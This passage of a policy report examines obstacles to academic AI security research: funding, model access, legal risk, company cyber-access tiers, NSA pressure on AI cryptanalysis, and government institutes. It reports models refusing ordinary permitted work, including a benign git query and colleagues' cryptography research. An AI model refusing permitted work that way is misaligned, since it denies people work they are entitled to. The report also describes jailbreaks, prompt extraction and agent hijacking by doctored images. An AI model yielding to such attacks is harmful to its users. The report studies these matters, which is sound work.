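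Public programs can fill part of the gap. The National AI Research Resource gives US academics time on government and company computers, and NSF names it as a key investment for 2027. NSF has also asked for $81 million to continue building a national supercomputing facility. But its 2027 request would cut the computing directorate's spending on infrastructure by 29 percent and on research by 68 percent. If Congress agreed, academics might find it harder to pay students than to get computer time for them.

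Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a language model whose code, weights and training data are all public. Open training data lets security researchers trace a model's behaviour back to particular texts, including any that an attacker might have planted. But the team did not set out to compete with frontier models, so Apertus is a poor substitute for them in tests of dangerous skills.

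### Whether security suffers more than other AI research

Shortages of money, people and computers cannot by themselves explain why safety papers were so rare at the main machine-learning conferences until 2022, because a shortage that halved all AI research would leave security's share unchanged. Safety papers have also become much more common since then despite the shortages. The recent funding cuts may not have had their full effect yet, however, because papers appear long after the grants that pay for them.

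In some ways security researchers' funding is better protected than that of other academics. The White House's 2026 request would have cut funding for several sciences but kept it level for AI research, according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. For 2027 the administration wants to cut NSF's AI spending by 32 percent and the agency's overall regular budget by 55 percent. Security researchers can also seek money from defence agencies, which have little reason to fund work on topics such as the fairness of hiring software.

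A shortage of money probably limits research on defences more than research on attacks, because defences need more testing. A student can show that an attack works using one released model and a few hours of computing, but a defence may require retraining the model and repeating every test when a new model comes out. A poorly funded research group therefore has a financial reason to choose attacks, as well as the career reasons.

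Security research could also suffer more than other AI research when people leave universities, because few people know both machine learning and computer security well, and both industries want to hire them. This is plausible, but the study of seven million papers covered AI researchers in general, so it cannot confirm the effect. Future recruitment is also uncertain. NSF has made its first awards under a scholarship scheme that combines AI with cybersecurity, but the 2027 budget request would cut funding for its long-running cybersecurity scholarships from $72 million to $22 million.

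Research on misuse is the clearest case of unequal treatment. In April 2025 NSF said it would no longer give priority to research on misinformation because such work could infringe on free speech, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Social scientists, who study how fraud and propaganda affect people, have fared worse than computer scientists. Grant Witness counts 266 terminated grants in NSF's social science directorate, three times as many as in computing. By August 2026 the directorate had made only 84 new grants that fiscal year, about 11 percent of its usual number. Most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and Wen reports that political science and sociology received none. The 2027 budget request would close the directorate.

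## Access to models, legal risk and secrecy

Even a university with ample money and staff needs a company's cooperation to study that company's most capable models or its records of misuse. The company can refuse researchers access, close their accounts or sue them, and governments can limit what anyone may test or publish.

### What researchers need from companies

To test a model that is already on sale, researchers need at least an account and permission to send it hostile requests, and many studies need more. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of people who test language and image models. These researchers often need the scores a model gives to each possible next word, which show how close it came to a different answer. They need the version from before safety training as well as the finished one, to measure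 what the training changed. They also need a version that stays the same, because they cannot repeat an experiment if the company has since updated the model.

Outsiders also learn little from a refusal because they may not be able to tell which defence worked. A separate filter may have caught the request, the model itself may have declined, or the website may have cut off the answer.

Models with downloadable weights solve most of these problems, since researchers can run them privately without an account that a company could close. Longpre and colleagues found that most such testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download, and OpenAI's models, which were powerful and very widely used. Researchers often had to choose between full access to an open model and limited access to a product with millions of users, where a flaw would matter more.

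Researchers who study misuse also need records of what attackers asked models for and what they did with the answers, but companies publish only selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse. Academics can learn from these cases how an attack worked, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the cases and knows only about the attackers it caught. Companies have good reasons not to release the full records, which contain customers' private conversations and could show criminals how to avoid detection.

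### Terms of service, account bans and the law

Security researchers routinely do things that AI companies forbid, such as jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies and found that the terms of service typically let the company close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Users who lose access this way can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and they may struggle to open a new account if the company has blocked their credit card and email address. A university group could also lose the account it uses for all its other projects.

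Two American laws add to the risk, and some violations of either are crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. If a student pays for a chatbot and tricks it into revealing its hidden instructions, the company could argue that the subscription did not cover those instructions. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by holding that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to see, but how it applies to jailbreaks is still uncertain. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, and a company could claim that its safety filter is such a lock.

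Longpre and colleagues argued that the danger was real because companies had used both laws against security researchers. They also noted that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its model to gather evidence. In 2022 the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Even a weak lawsuit could deter a doctoral student, who lacks the money and time to fight it.

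The fear seems to affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues reported that some chose milder tests than they otherwise would have, for example by testing text rather than images or a model's use of tools. Others waited for someone else to try a method first, or shared their findings only with friends. This is direct evidence that access rules can distort the choice of problem, but it comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it cannot show how many others gave up.

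Legal risk is a poor explanation for the slow start. Until 2022, most academics who attacked models had trained or downloaded the models themselves, so they did not need a company's permission. Research on attacking language models then grew quickly even though the restrictive terms were in force. The terms probably affected which attacks researchers tried more than how many researchers took up the subject.

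Companies have a strong reason for the restrictions because a student and a criminal may send exactly the same request. Anthropic describes cybersecurity as particularly hard to police because it is often dual-use. Automatic filters inevitably block some innocent work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings of git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused because the request seemed to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

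### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who keep to agreed rules. The legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, to treat their tests as authorised under the computer-crime law, and to make no claim under the copyright law. The technical safe harbour would commit it to try not to penalise their accounts, to offer an open appeals process, and to restore any account it had closed by mistake.

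In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. Anyone who came across another user's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

The danger is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that the legal protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. Someone who sold a flaw to a fraud gang would have broken the rules and could not claim protection in court. This answer works less well for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to block a dangerous request before it can see what the user does with the result.

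For account access, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies should vet researchers in advance. Each body would give its own researchers access through a key that the company could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Companies would not have to review every application themselves, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that companies could still favour friendly institutions when choosing partners.

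The hardest disagreement was over who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection for conventional security research but kept that decision to themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, since a company could otherwise withdraw its protection from a researcher who embarrassed it. A company might answer that it will take the blame if an outsider vouches for the wrong person. Any company could promise only that it would not sue, which would not protect a researcher from prosecutors or anyone else with a legal claim.

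OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Anthropic later opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. It also invited academics and others to criticise its rules for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from Section 1201 for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which a copyright exemption would not change.

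### Who got trusted access in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies put more effort into vetting users than into protecting unvetted ones. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to organisations it selected. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations lobbied for access for two months, and by early June Anthropic had expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI vetted both researchers and organisations for access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which they could use to find bugs and study malware.

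Anthropic has since published detailed entry rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
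| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Universities may apply as organisations, but the upper tiers suit them poorly. For Red Team Access, Anthropic describes the evidence it wants from companies' own testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams, but has no separate category for academic laboratories. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their people use and restrict outgoing network traffic. A bank's security department may already do all this, but a professor whose students work on their own laptops probably does not. Professors who apply as individuals can get only Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. Universities' eligibility also doesn't show that many have been accepted.

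The programme is mainly for people who want to use Claude as a tool. It relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so someone studying whether Claude would help a terrorist make a pathogen faces the same blocks as any other customer. It also does not provide logs of misuse. Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, the kind of power Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up.

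*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes reasonable arguments for tiered access to models. A company can give vetted experts a model without its usual guardrails, control where they use it, and reduce its own legal exposure. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data, which helps it detect customers who abuse the extra freedom. RUSI criticises the tiers on accountability, because companies set them separately and people who are denied access may have no recourse. Some security researchers have said they do not understand what kind of access they have received.

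Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, rejects restriction more broadly. Saxe argues that defenders have more to gain from a powerful model because they outnumber attackers, own more computing power, and control the software under attack. Saxe adds that attackers can use open models only months behind the best closed ones, and will avoid a company's own service because its staff watch for abuse. Saxe would therefore release the best models widely, with monitoring and quick responses to misuse.

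Some attackers have been less cautious than Saxe expects. The novice who breached 14 companies used Claude and Codex. RUSI also mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. But Anthropic disclosed that operation, which supports Saxe's point that companies can watch what happens on their own services. Settling the matter would require figures for how much harm attackers do with closed models and how much more defenders would prevent if everyone had access to those models, and neither side has them.

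### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers can also lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its two newest models by "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. RUSI notes that the order came three days after the launch of Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone.

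The government cited national security, and RUSI links the order to a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had extra guardrails. If someone could reliably get past those guardrails, any customer abroad could obtain hacking skills that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. Export controls gave officials a quick way to prevent this while they found out how serious the flaw was.

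Anthropic disputed the facts. According to Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, the company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique. Two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift it and to set up an open and scientific process for assessing such risks. They conceded that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that rival products, including Chinese ones, had equivalent abilities.

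The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. A gap of 19 days is short for most research, but an academic who had planned a year of experiments on Fable 5 could not have known how long it would last. The order's wording was particularly awkward for universities because many doctoral students in American computing departments are foreign nationals. A laboratory that complied strictly might have had to exclude much of its staff even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans.

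### When publication helps attackers

Academics publish so that others can check and extend their work, but a published attack also reaches criminals. Warning the affected company before publication works poorly when nobody can fix the flaw quickly, for example because it is built into a trained model or into the mathematics of an encryption method that millions of devices use.

Secrecy then protects people only until someone else finds the same flaw. Suppose that an adversary has a 5 percent chance of finding it in any month. The chance of discovery within *n* months is:

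1 − 0.95ⁿ

That comes to 26 percent after six months, 46 percent after a year and 84 percent after three years. A short delay can therefore do a lot of good if defenders use it to replace the vulnerable system. A long delay does much less good and prevents outside researchers from testing the replacement against the new attack. People who disagree about publication often disagree about that monthly chance, which nobody can measure well.

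Universities may also give away sensitive work unintentionally. In March 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of foreign states' attempts to obtain AI research from British universities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* explains that the data behind a model can be as valuable as the model, since it may offer insights into defence planning. The study, which Cardiff University researchers co-wrote, found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that academics had little incentive to follow the government's existing security guidance, according to the university's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025).

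The reasons are similar to those that discourage academics from protective work. Checking a foreign partner takes time, and the academics who do it lack a clear picture of current threats. They also struggle to predict how someone might misuse their results. A security review delays the researcher's own paper, while the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the guidance is not binding and that academics have a culture of open sharing.

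The study made 13 recommendations, including that universities should have to train new staff and research students in security before they can receive grants. The government should regularly name the foreign institutions it considers high-risk and fund a larger team to advise academics. UKRI, the main public research funder, should offer grants for security activities. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* also reports a call for standard risk reviews before AI research is published. The proposals would change academics' incentives through money and conditions, though compulsory training alone does not make them willing to delay a paper.

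### The cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers argued over reviews before publication almost half a century earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. Academics and businesses soon took it up, and the NSA feared their papers would help foreign governments protect their messages or expose weaknesses in American codes.

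In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that published much of the new work. Without naming his employer, he warned that researchers publishing this work might be breaking export laws that classed cryptography with weapons. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that his students should not risk presenting their papers at a conference that October, so Hellman presented the work while they stood beside him. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months after protests.

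The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. He argued in public that unrestricted publication could damage national security, and wanted some legal power to prevent it. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors could voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain any objections, but the authors could still publish. Davida dissented because he thought that even voluntary review threatened academic freedom and that the NSA had not proved its case.

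The arrangement largely ended the dispute over academic papers. The agency could try to persuade authors but had no power to silence them. Cryptographers held the first of their annual Crypto conferences in California the same year, and public research flourished. Arguments over products continued, and the NSA's critics still recall them. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and that would have let officials hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Castro argues that the episode shows why governments should let outsiders attack the systems they endorse.

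### The limits of December 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies were themselves publishing attacks on cryptographic algorithms. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Anthropic consulted academic experts before releasing its results. The company also worked with researchers from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin to build a public test of how well AI can break codes.

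More serious discoveries changed the companies' approach. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

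The government had been trying to contain such work for months. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what customers could do, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become legal requirements or how widely they would apply.

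VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that some officials worried China would steal the companies' results and use them to break codes. Spies have less to steal if a company pauses its research or limits it to a few people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority over such work because the national security interest was so strong. The NSA has denied that it wants to slow technological progress and says it is helping the companies protect their research from foreign spies.

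On 8 December Anthropic extended restrictions to its customers, banning them from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). According to Constantin (*Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, 2026), the ban also covers solving the mathematical problems that keep this cryptography secure. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI's skill in cryptography was improving rapidly and "our safeguards need to keep pace" (TechSpot, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*, 2026).

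Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, objected the same day in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that broad limits could be a catastrophe for public research. Engineers need the best models to find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Large companies may negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers cannot. He expects some American academics to move to Europe, others to join AI companies and work in secret, and talented foreign students to stay away. The NSA could then gain the control over academic cryptography that he says it has sought at various times for fifty years.

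Much of this is prediction, but Grubbs also reports that models have begun to refuse to help with colleagues' ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic concedes that its filters may block permitted research, including the design of new codes and some number theory. It expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions with its Opus model, but the share could be much higher among cryptographers. If cryptographers accounted for 0.01 percent of all sessions, for example, and every affected session were theirs, the filters could affect up to 60 percent of their sessions.

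The comparison with 1981 supports some of Grubbs's alarm:

| | Voluntary review from 1981 | Anthropic's rule of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | A group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer | Anthropic, during talks between AI companies and the government |
| When it applies | After the research, before publication | During the research |
| If the researcher disagrees | The researcher may publish anyway | The filter still blocks the work, though users can report mistakes |
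| What it leaves free | All research and publication | Research without Claude |

Anthropic's new rule gives academics neither the formal role nor the final decision they had under the earlier settlement. But it does not forbid anyone to publish, and a cryptographer can still use pencil and paper, an open model or another company's product. The rule would become much more like the controls Grubbs fears if other companies adopted it and the government required clearances for university researchers too.

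The same alternatives make the rule less effective as a protection, because a foreign intelligence service can also use open models. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who has written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts made the same case against the NSA's proposals. The best argument for the limits is that even a six-month delay would give more organisations time to replace vulnerable codes.

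Anthropic's rule covers attacks on new cryptographic standards as well as the old ones they are replacing, and it applies even to members of the Cyber Verification Program. A university cryptographer therefore cannot currently get permission for such work by joining the programme. A narrower rule might exempt academics who test the new standards, because it would be most useful to know about a flaw before everyone has switched.

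## Government-backed institutes and competitions

An academic who wants to work on AI security may lack money, a realistic problem, a powerful model to test or a way to get credit for the work. Since 2023 the British and American governments have set up institutes and competitions that offer some of these, on very different terms. One British programme pays for whole doctorates but expects to classify most of its work, while another publishes its joint research but offers funding only case by case.

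### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence in November 2024. Its initial funding was £8.2 million, from a national security fund that several departments share (LASR, 2024). According to Sims, writing in the magazine Security Matters, the government invited companies to invest as well. It also planned to work with other countries, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking states. The Foreign Office leads the programme, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024).

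LASR's research partners are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute. Plexal, a London innovation company, handles relations with industry. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, Belfast's cybersecurity centre works with companies to develop and demonstrate security technology that uses AI. The Turing does its own research and arranges more with academics elsewhere in Britain and in close allied countries.

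LASR's most substantial offer to academics is doctoral studentships. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* announced a first group of ten students, supported by the departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. If each studentship cost £30,000 a year in fees and living expenses and lasted four years, the ten would cost £1.2 million, or about 15 percent of the initial fund.

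A studentship reserved for AI security removes one reason for supervisors to avoid the subject, because they do not have to win a grant first. It also brings in mathematicians and physicists who might never have applied to a security programme. But the students still face the usual career pressure to work on attacks, which are quicker to develop than defences.

### Intelligence agencies and secrecy

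Plexal lists GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, among LASR's partners, along with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Public descriptions of LASR give little detail about each agency's role. In principle, the agencies could tell researchers how hostile states attack AI systems, which academics studying adversarial examples rarely knew.

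That knowledge comes with restrictions. In December 2024 Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that "most of LASR's work will be classified", according to Parallel Parliament. He also said that LASR was at an early stage and would set its research priorities with industry and academia. Researchers cannot publish classified results as ordinary conference papers, and hiring committees may never learn of them. A doctoral student would probably also struggle to base a thesis on such results, since outside examiners have to read it and universities normally make it public.

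Oxford's announcement does not mention security clearance for the students, but at least one administrator needs it. The University of Oxford's *LASR Operations Manager* (2025) advertised a post that required two levels of vetting, the higher of which is for people who regularly handle top-secret material. A similar requirement for students would exclude many foreign applicants, because vetting usually requires several years' residence in Britain.

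Three months before LASR's launch, the Alan Turing Institute issued a call for proposals that shows how academics can do unclassified work for government agencies. The *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) offered teams at British universities and research institutes between £50,000 and £200,000 for projects lasting three to six months. The call was not part of LASR but belonged to a longer programme in AI security that worked closely with government.

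The Turing asked researchers to get its approval before publishing and promised not to withhold it unreasonably. Researchers did not need formal clearance, though some might have to fill in a form for a basic background check. These terms are much less restrictive than classification, but they give academics less freedom than cryptographers had under their 1981 settlement with the NSA, because the funder makes the final decision. An author who disagrees would have to argue that the refusal was unreasonable.

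The call was quick for research funding. Applications closed on 2 September, the Turing planned to announce results two weeks later, and the first projects could start on 1 October. The grants covered the full cost of the work, including overheads. A six-month project funded at the top rate received the equivalent of £400,000 a year, more than the $300,000 a year that the largest grant from NSF's security programme provides when spread over four years.

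The Alan Turing Institute wanted people who could start at once, so universities had to confirm that they already employed the researchers and would not need to recruit anyone. The money could therefore redirect an existing group for a few months, but not train a new specialist. Teams also had to attend monthly technical meetings and deliver two reports, a demonstration, and any code they had written. Little of this helps with promotion unless the researchers also turn it into a paper.

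The call lists dozens of questions. Some are highly abstract, such as whether tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics, can describe how sensitive a model is to new data. Others are very practical, such as how easily people banned by a company can get past its identity checks and open new accounts, or how well a safety test still applies after someone has compressed or retrained the model.

The Turing also complained that academic papers reported the downsides of defences in an "ad hoc and patchy" way, and asked for methods that would cover running time, engineering effort, fairness and lost accuracy together. A company needs such figures to decide whether a robust model is worth buying, as Raff and colleagues' equation shows. In its call, the institute also encouraged teams to report failed approaches, which conference reviewers seldom reward.

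In other respects the Turing shared academia's preferences. It said a theorist should lead each project, and it valued analytical solutions above experimental results. It largely set aside research on AI-driven cyberattacks for the first year because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive.

### LASR's output so far

Much of the public work from LASR's Oxford partners is guidance rather than new attacks or defences. A report from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) classifies the components of AI systems and the ways each can fail or be attacked. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain* also describes work on an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts that went into a system. A buyer could use one to check whether a product contains a model or dataset that someone has tampered with.

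The centre has also written a questionnaire-like tool, *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), which governments can use to assess how well prepared their countries are for AI-related security risks. GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness* describes a trial of the tool in Cyprus, where the centre had already reviewed national cybersecurity twice. In autumn 2025, GCSCC showed LASR projects at side events during its conference in Oxford. This work is useful and suits a policy centre, but it would do little to help a computer scientist who needs to publish at USENIX Security.

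LASR has run more visible programmes for small companies than for universities. LASR (2024) calls Validate, which started in 2025, its first programme. Six British firms took part, including Fendr, which makes tools to stop staff leaking confidential data into chatbots, and Syncrosis, which tries to detect poisoned queries and prompt injection. LASR ran a second programme, on AI agents, with support from the American company Cisco (LASR, 2025). For this programme, LASR asked for ways to stop agents impersonating one another, control which documents an agent can retrieve, and protect the software that agents run on.

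Academics can benefit from these programmes indirectly. Researchers who took part met companies with real systems to protect, and Plexal asks businesses for examples of weaknesses in AI to guide later work. An academic with a working defence could also start a company. Mind Foundry, a firm in a later group on supply-chain security, was spun out of Oxford, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*. But the programmes are intended for companies, and professors who stay in academia gain contacts more than academic recognition.

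It is too early to judge LASR by its academic papers. Anyone who started a doctorate after the launch would have had little more than two years to work on it by December 2026, and outsiders cannot count classified results. The public signs of recruitment are not encouraging, though. LASR had no doctoral places on offer in March 2026, and in May the university opportunities section of its home page still contained placeholder text.

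### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, another LASR partner, has a more open relationship with universities. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, mainly to test advanced models, and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. After the change, academic research on misuse fit the institute's work more clearly, while research on fairness fit it less well.

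The institute's new remit still covers much more than attackers. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the agenda published that May covered AI-assisted cyberattacks, crime and dual-use science, as well as the manipulation of opinion and the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. The institute aims to do research that universities and companies cannot do or are not doing.

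The institute offers academics joint projects, which usually last four to six months. Its *Academic Engagement*, which still uses the old name, AI Safety Institute, lists past partners at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. The Carnegie Mellon project, with Zico Kolter, studied unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. If unlearning worked reliably, a developer could delete information about making pathogens from a model instead of relying on the model to refuse requests for it.

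Applicants send a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal, which is far less work than a normal grant application. They then refine the topic with the institute's staff. The institute sometimes also provides money or computing power. In return, it expects the partners to share their results publicly, for example as a joint conference paper, a dataset or free software.

This arrangement deals with the career problem better than LASR's does, because the academic can end up with an ordinary publication and well-informed co-authors. The short timetable also suits a student who cannot risk years on one idea, but it suits defences less well. The institute asks for relevant publications at the outset, which gives people already working in the field an advantage over the newcomers it might want to attract.

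The institute has tried to influence which problems academics choose even when it does not work with them. In 2024 it held workshops on the security of generative AI at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, and turned the discussions into a "problem book" of open questions. The topics were weaknesses in the software around models, the risks of building models into other applications, and the misuse of open and closed models. The book is free for anyone to use and costs the institute little, but it does not make conference reviewers more willing to accept papers that solve these practical problems.

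### Grants from the institute

In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for up to £200,000 per project. At the maximum grant, the fund would pay for 25 projects. It covered subjects including misuse, the protection of critical systems such as energy grids, and human oversight of AI.

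The selection rules differ from those of a conference. The government wanted "clear, tangible security solutions", which favours defences over attacks. It also gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without the grant. This is a sensible way to avoid funding work that academics would have done anyway. However, every applicant has a reason to claim that their project depends on the money, and assessors have no good way to check.

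The institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend and often involves no attacker. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project is a consortium in which the institute and other funders pool their money, and by March 2026 it was distributing up to £27 million. That is more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. Counting all the institute's grants as spending on AI security would therefore greatly overstate that spending.

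Acknowledgements in academic papers show some of what the institute has supported. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes an attack in which doctored images hijack agents that operate a computer. Adel Bibi, one of the Oxford researchers on the paper, had a "Fast Grant" from the institute. Another, Yarin Gal, had a fellowship that the British government funded through other channels. The paper also acknowledges Austrian and European funders and more than a dozen companies. With so many sources of support, the acknowledgements alone do not show whether the institute's grant made the paper possible.

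Academics have also worked inside the institute. Gal was a research director at the government taskforce that became the institute, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, has been a research director at the institute. Such posts let professors work with government staff and learn what the staff need without giving up their university careers. But only a few people can hold these posts, and they probably need an established reputation first.

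### The dispute over unreleased models

The institute can attract academics partly because it tests unreleased models. Companies are not obliged to provide these models, and according to techUK, the institute depends on partnerships with the developers. The benefits it advertises to outside academics include expert colleagues and the chance to influence official tests and policy, but not access to unreleased models. Even so, its staff can steer a joint project towards weaknesses they have seen in the newest systems.

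In September 2026 the American government interrupted that access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time that month. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim seems inconsistent with the institute's record, because it had usually tested models before their release.

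The institute could still use the models once they were on sale, but it lost time to find a serious flaw before millions of people had access. The effect was greater for models that a company does not release to the public at all. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) says that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the White House intervened.

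By 11 October the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a Telegraph report summarised by Butcher. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this. Britain was preparing at the time to call for tougher regulation of the same companies, which Butcher expected to cause further conflict with Washington.

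An interruption of a few weeks would not ruin most research, but it matters more in a project of only four to six months. Academics who plan such a project around the newest models now have to consider the risk that another government will cut off access. The institute is still in a stronger position than a university because a minister could lobby Washington on its behalf, whereas a professor who loses an account can usually only submit an appeal to the company.

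### The American consortium

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST, and in February 2024 added a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. According to *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security*, from founding member Ohio State University, the consortium would help write guidelines on cybersecurity testing, assessing what models can do, managing risk and identifying AI-generated content. These tasks came from an executive order by President Joe Biden.

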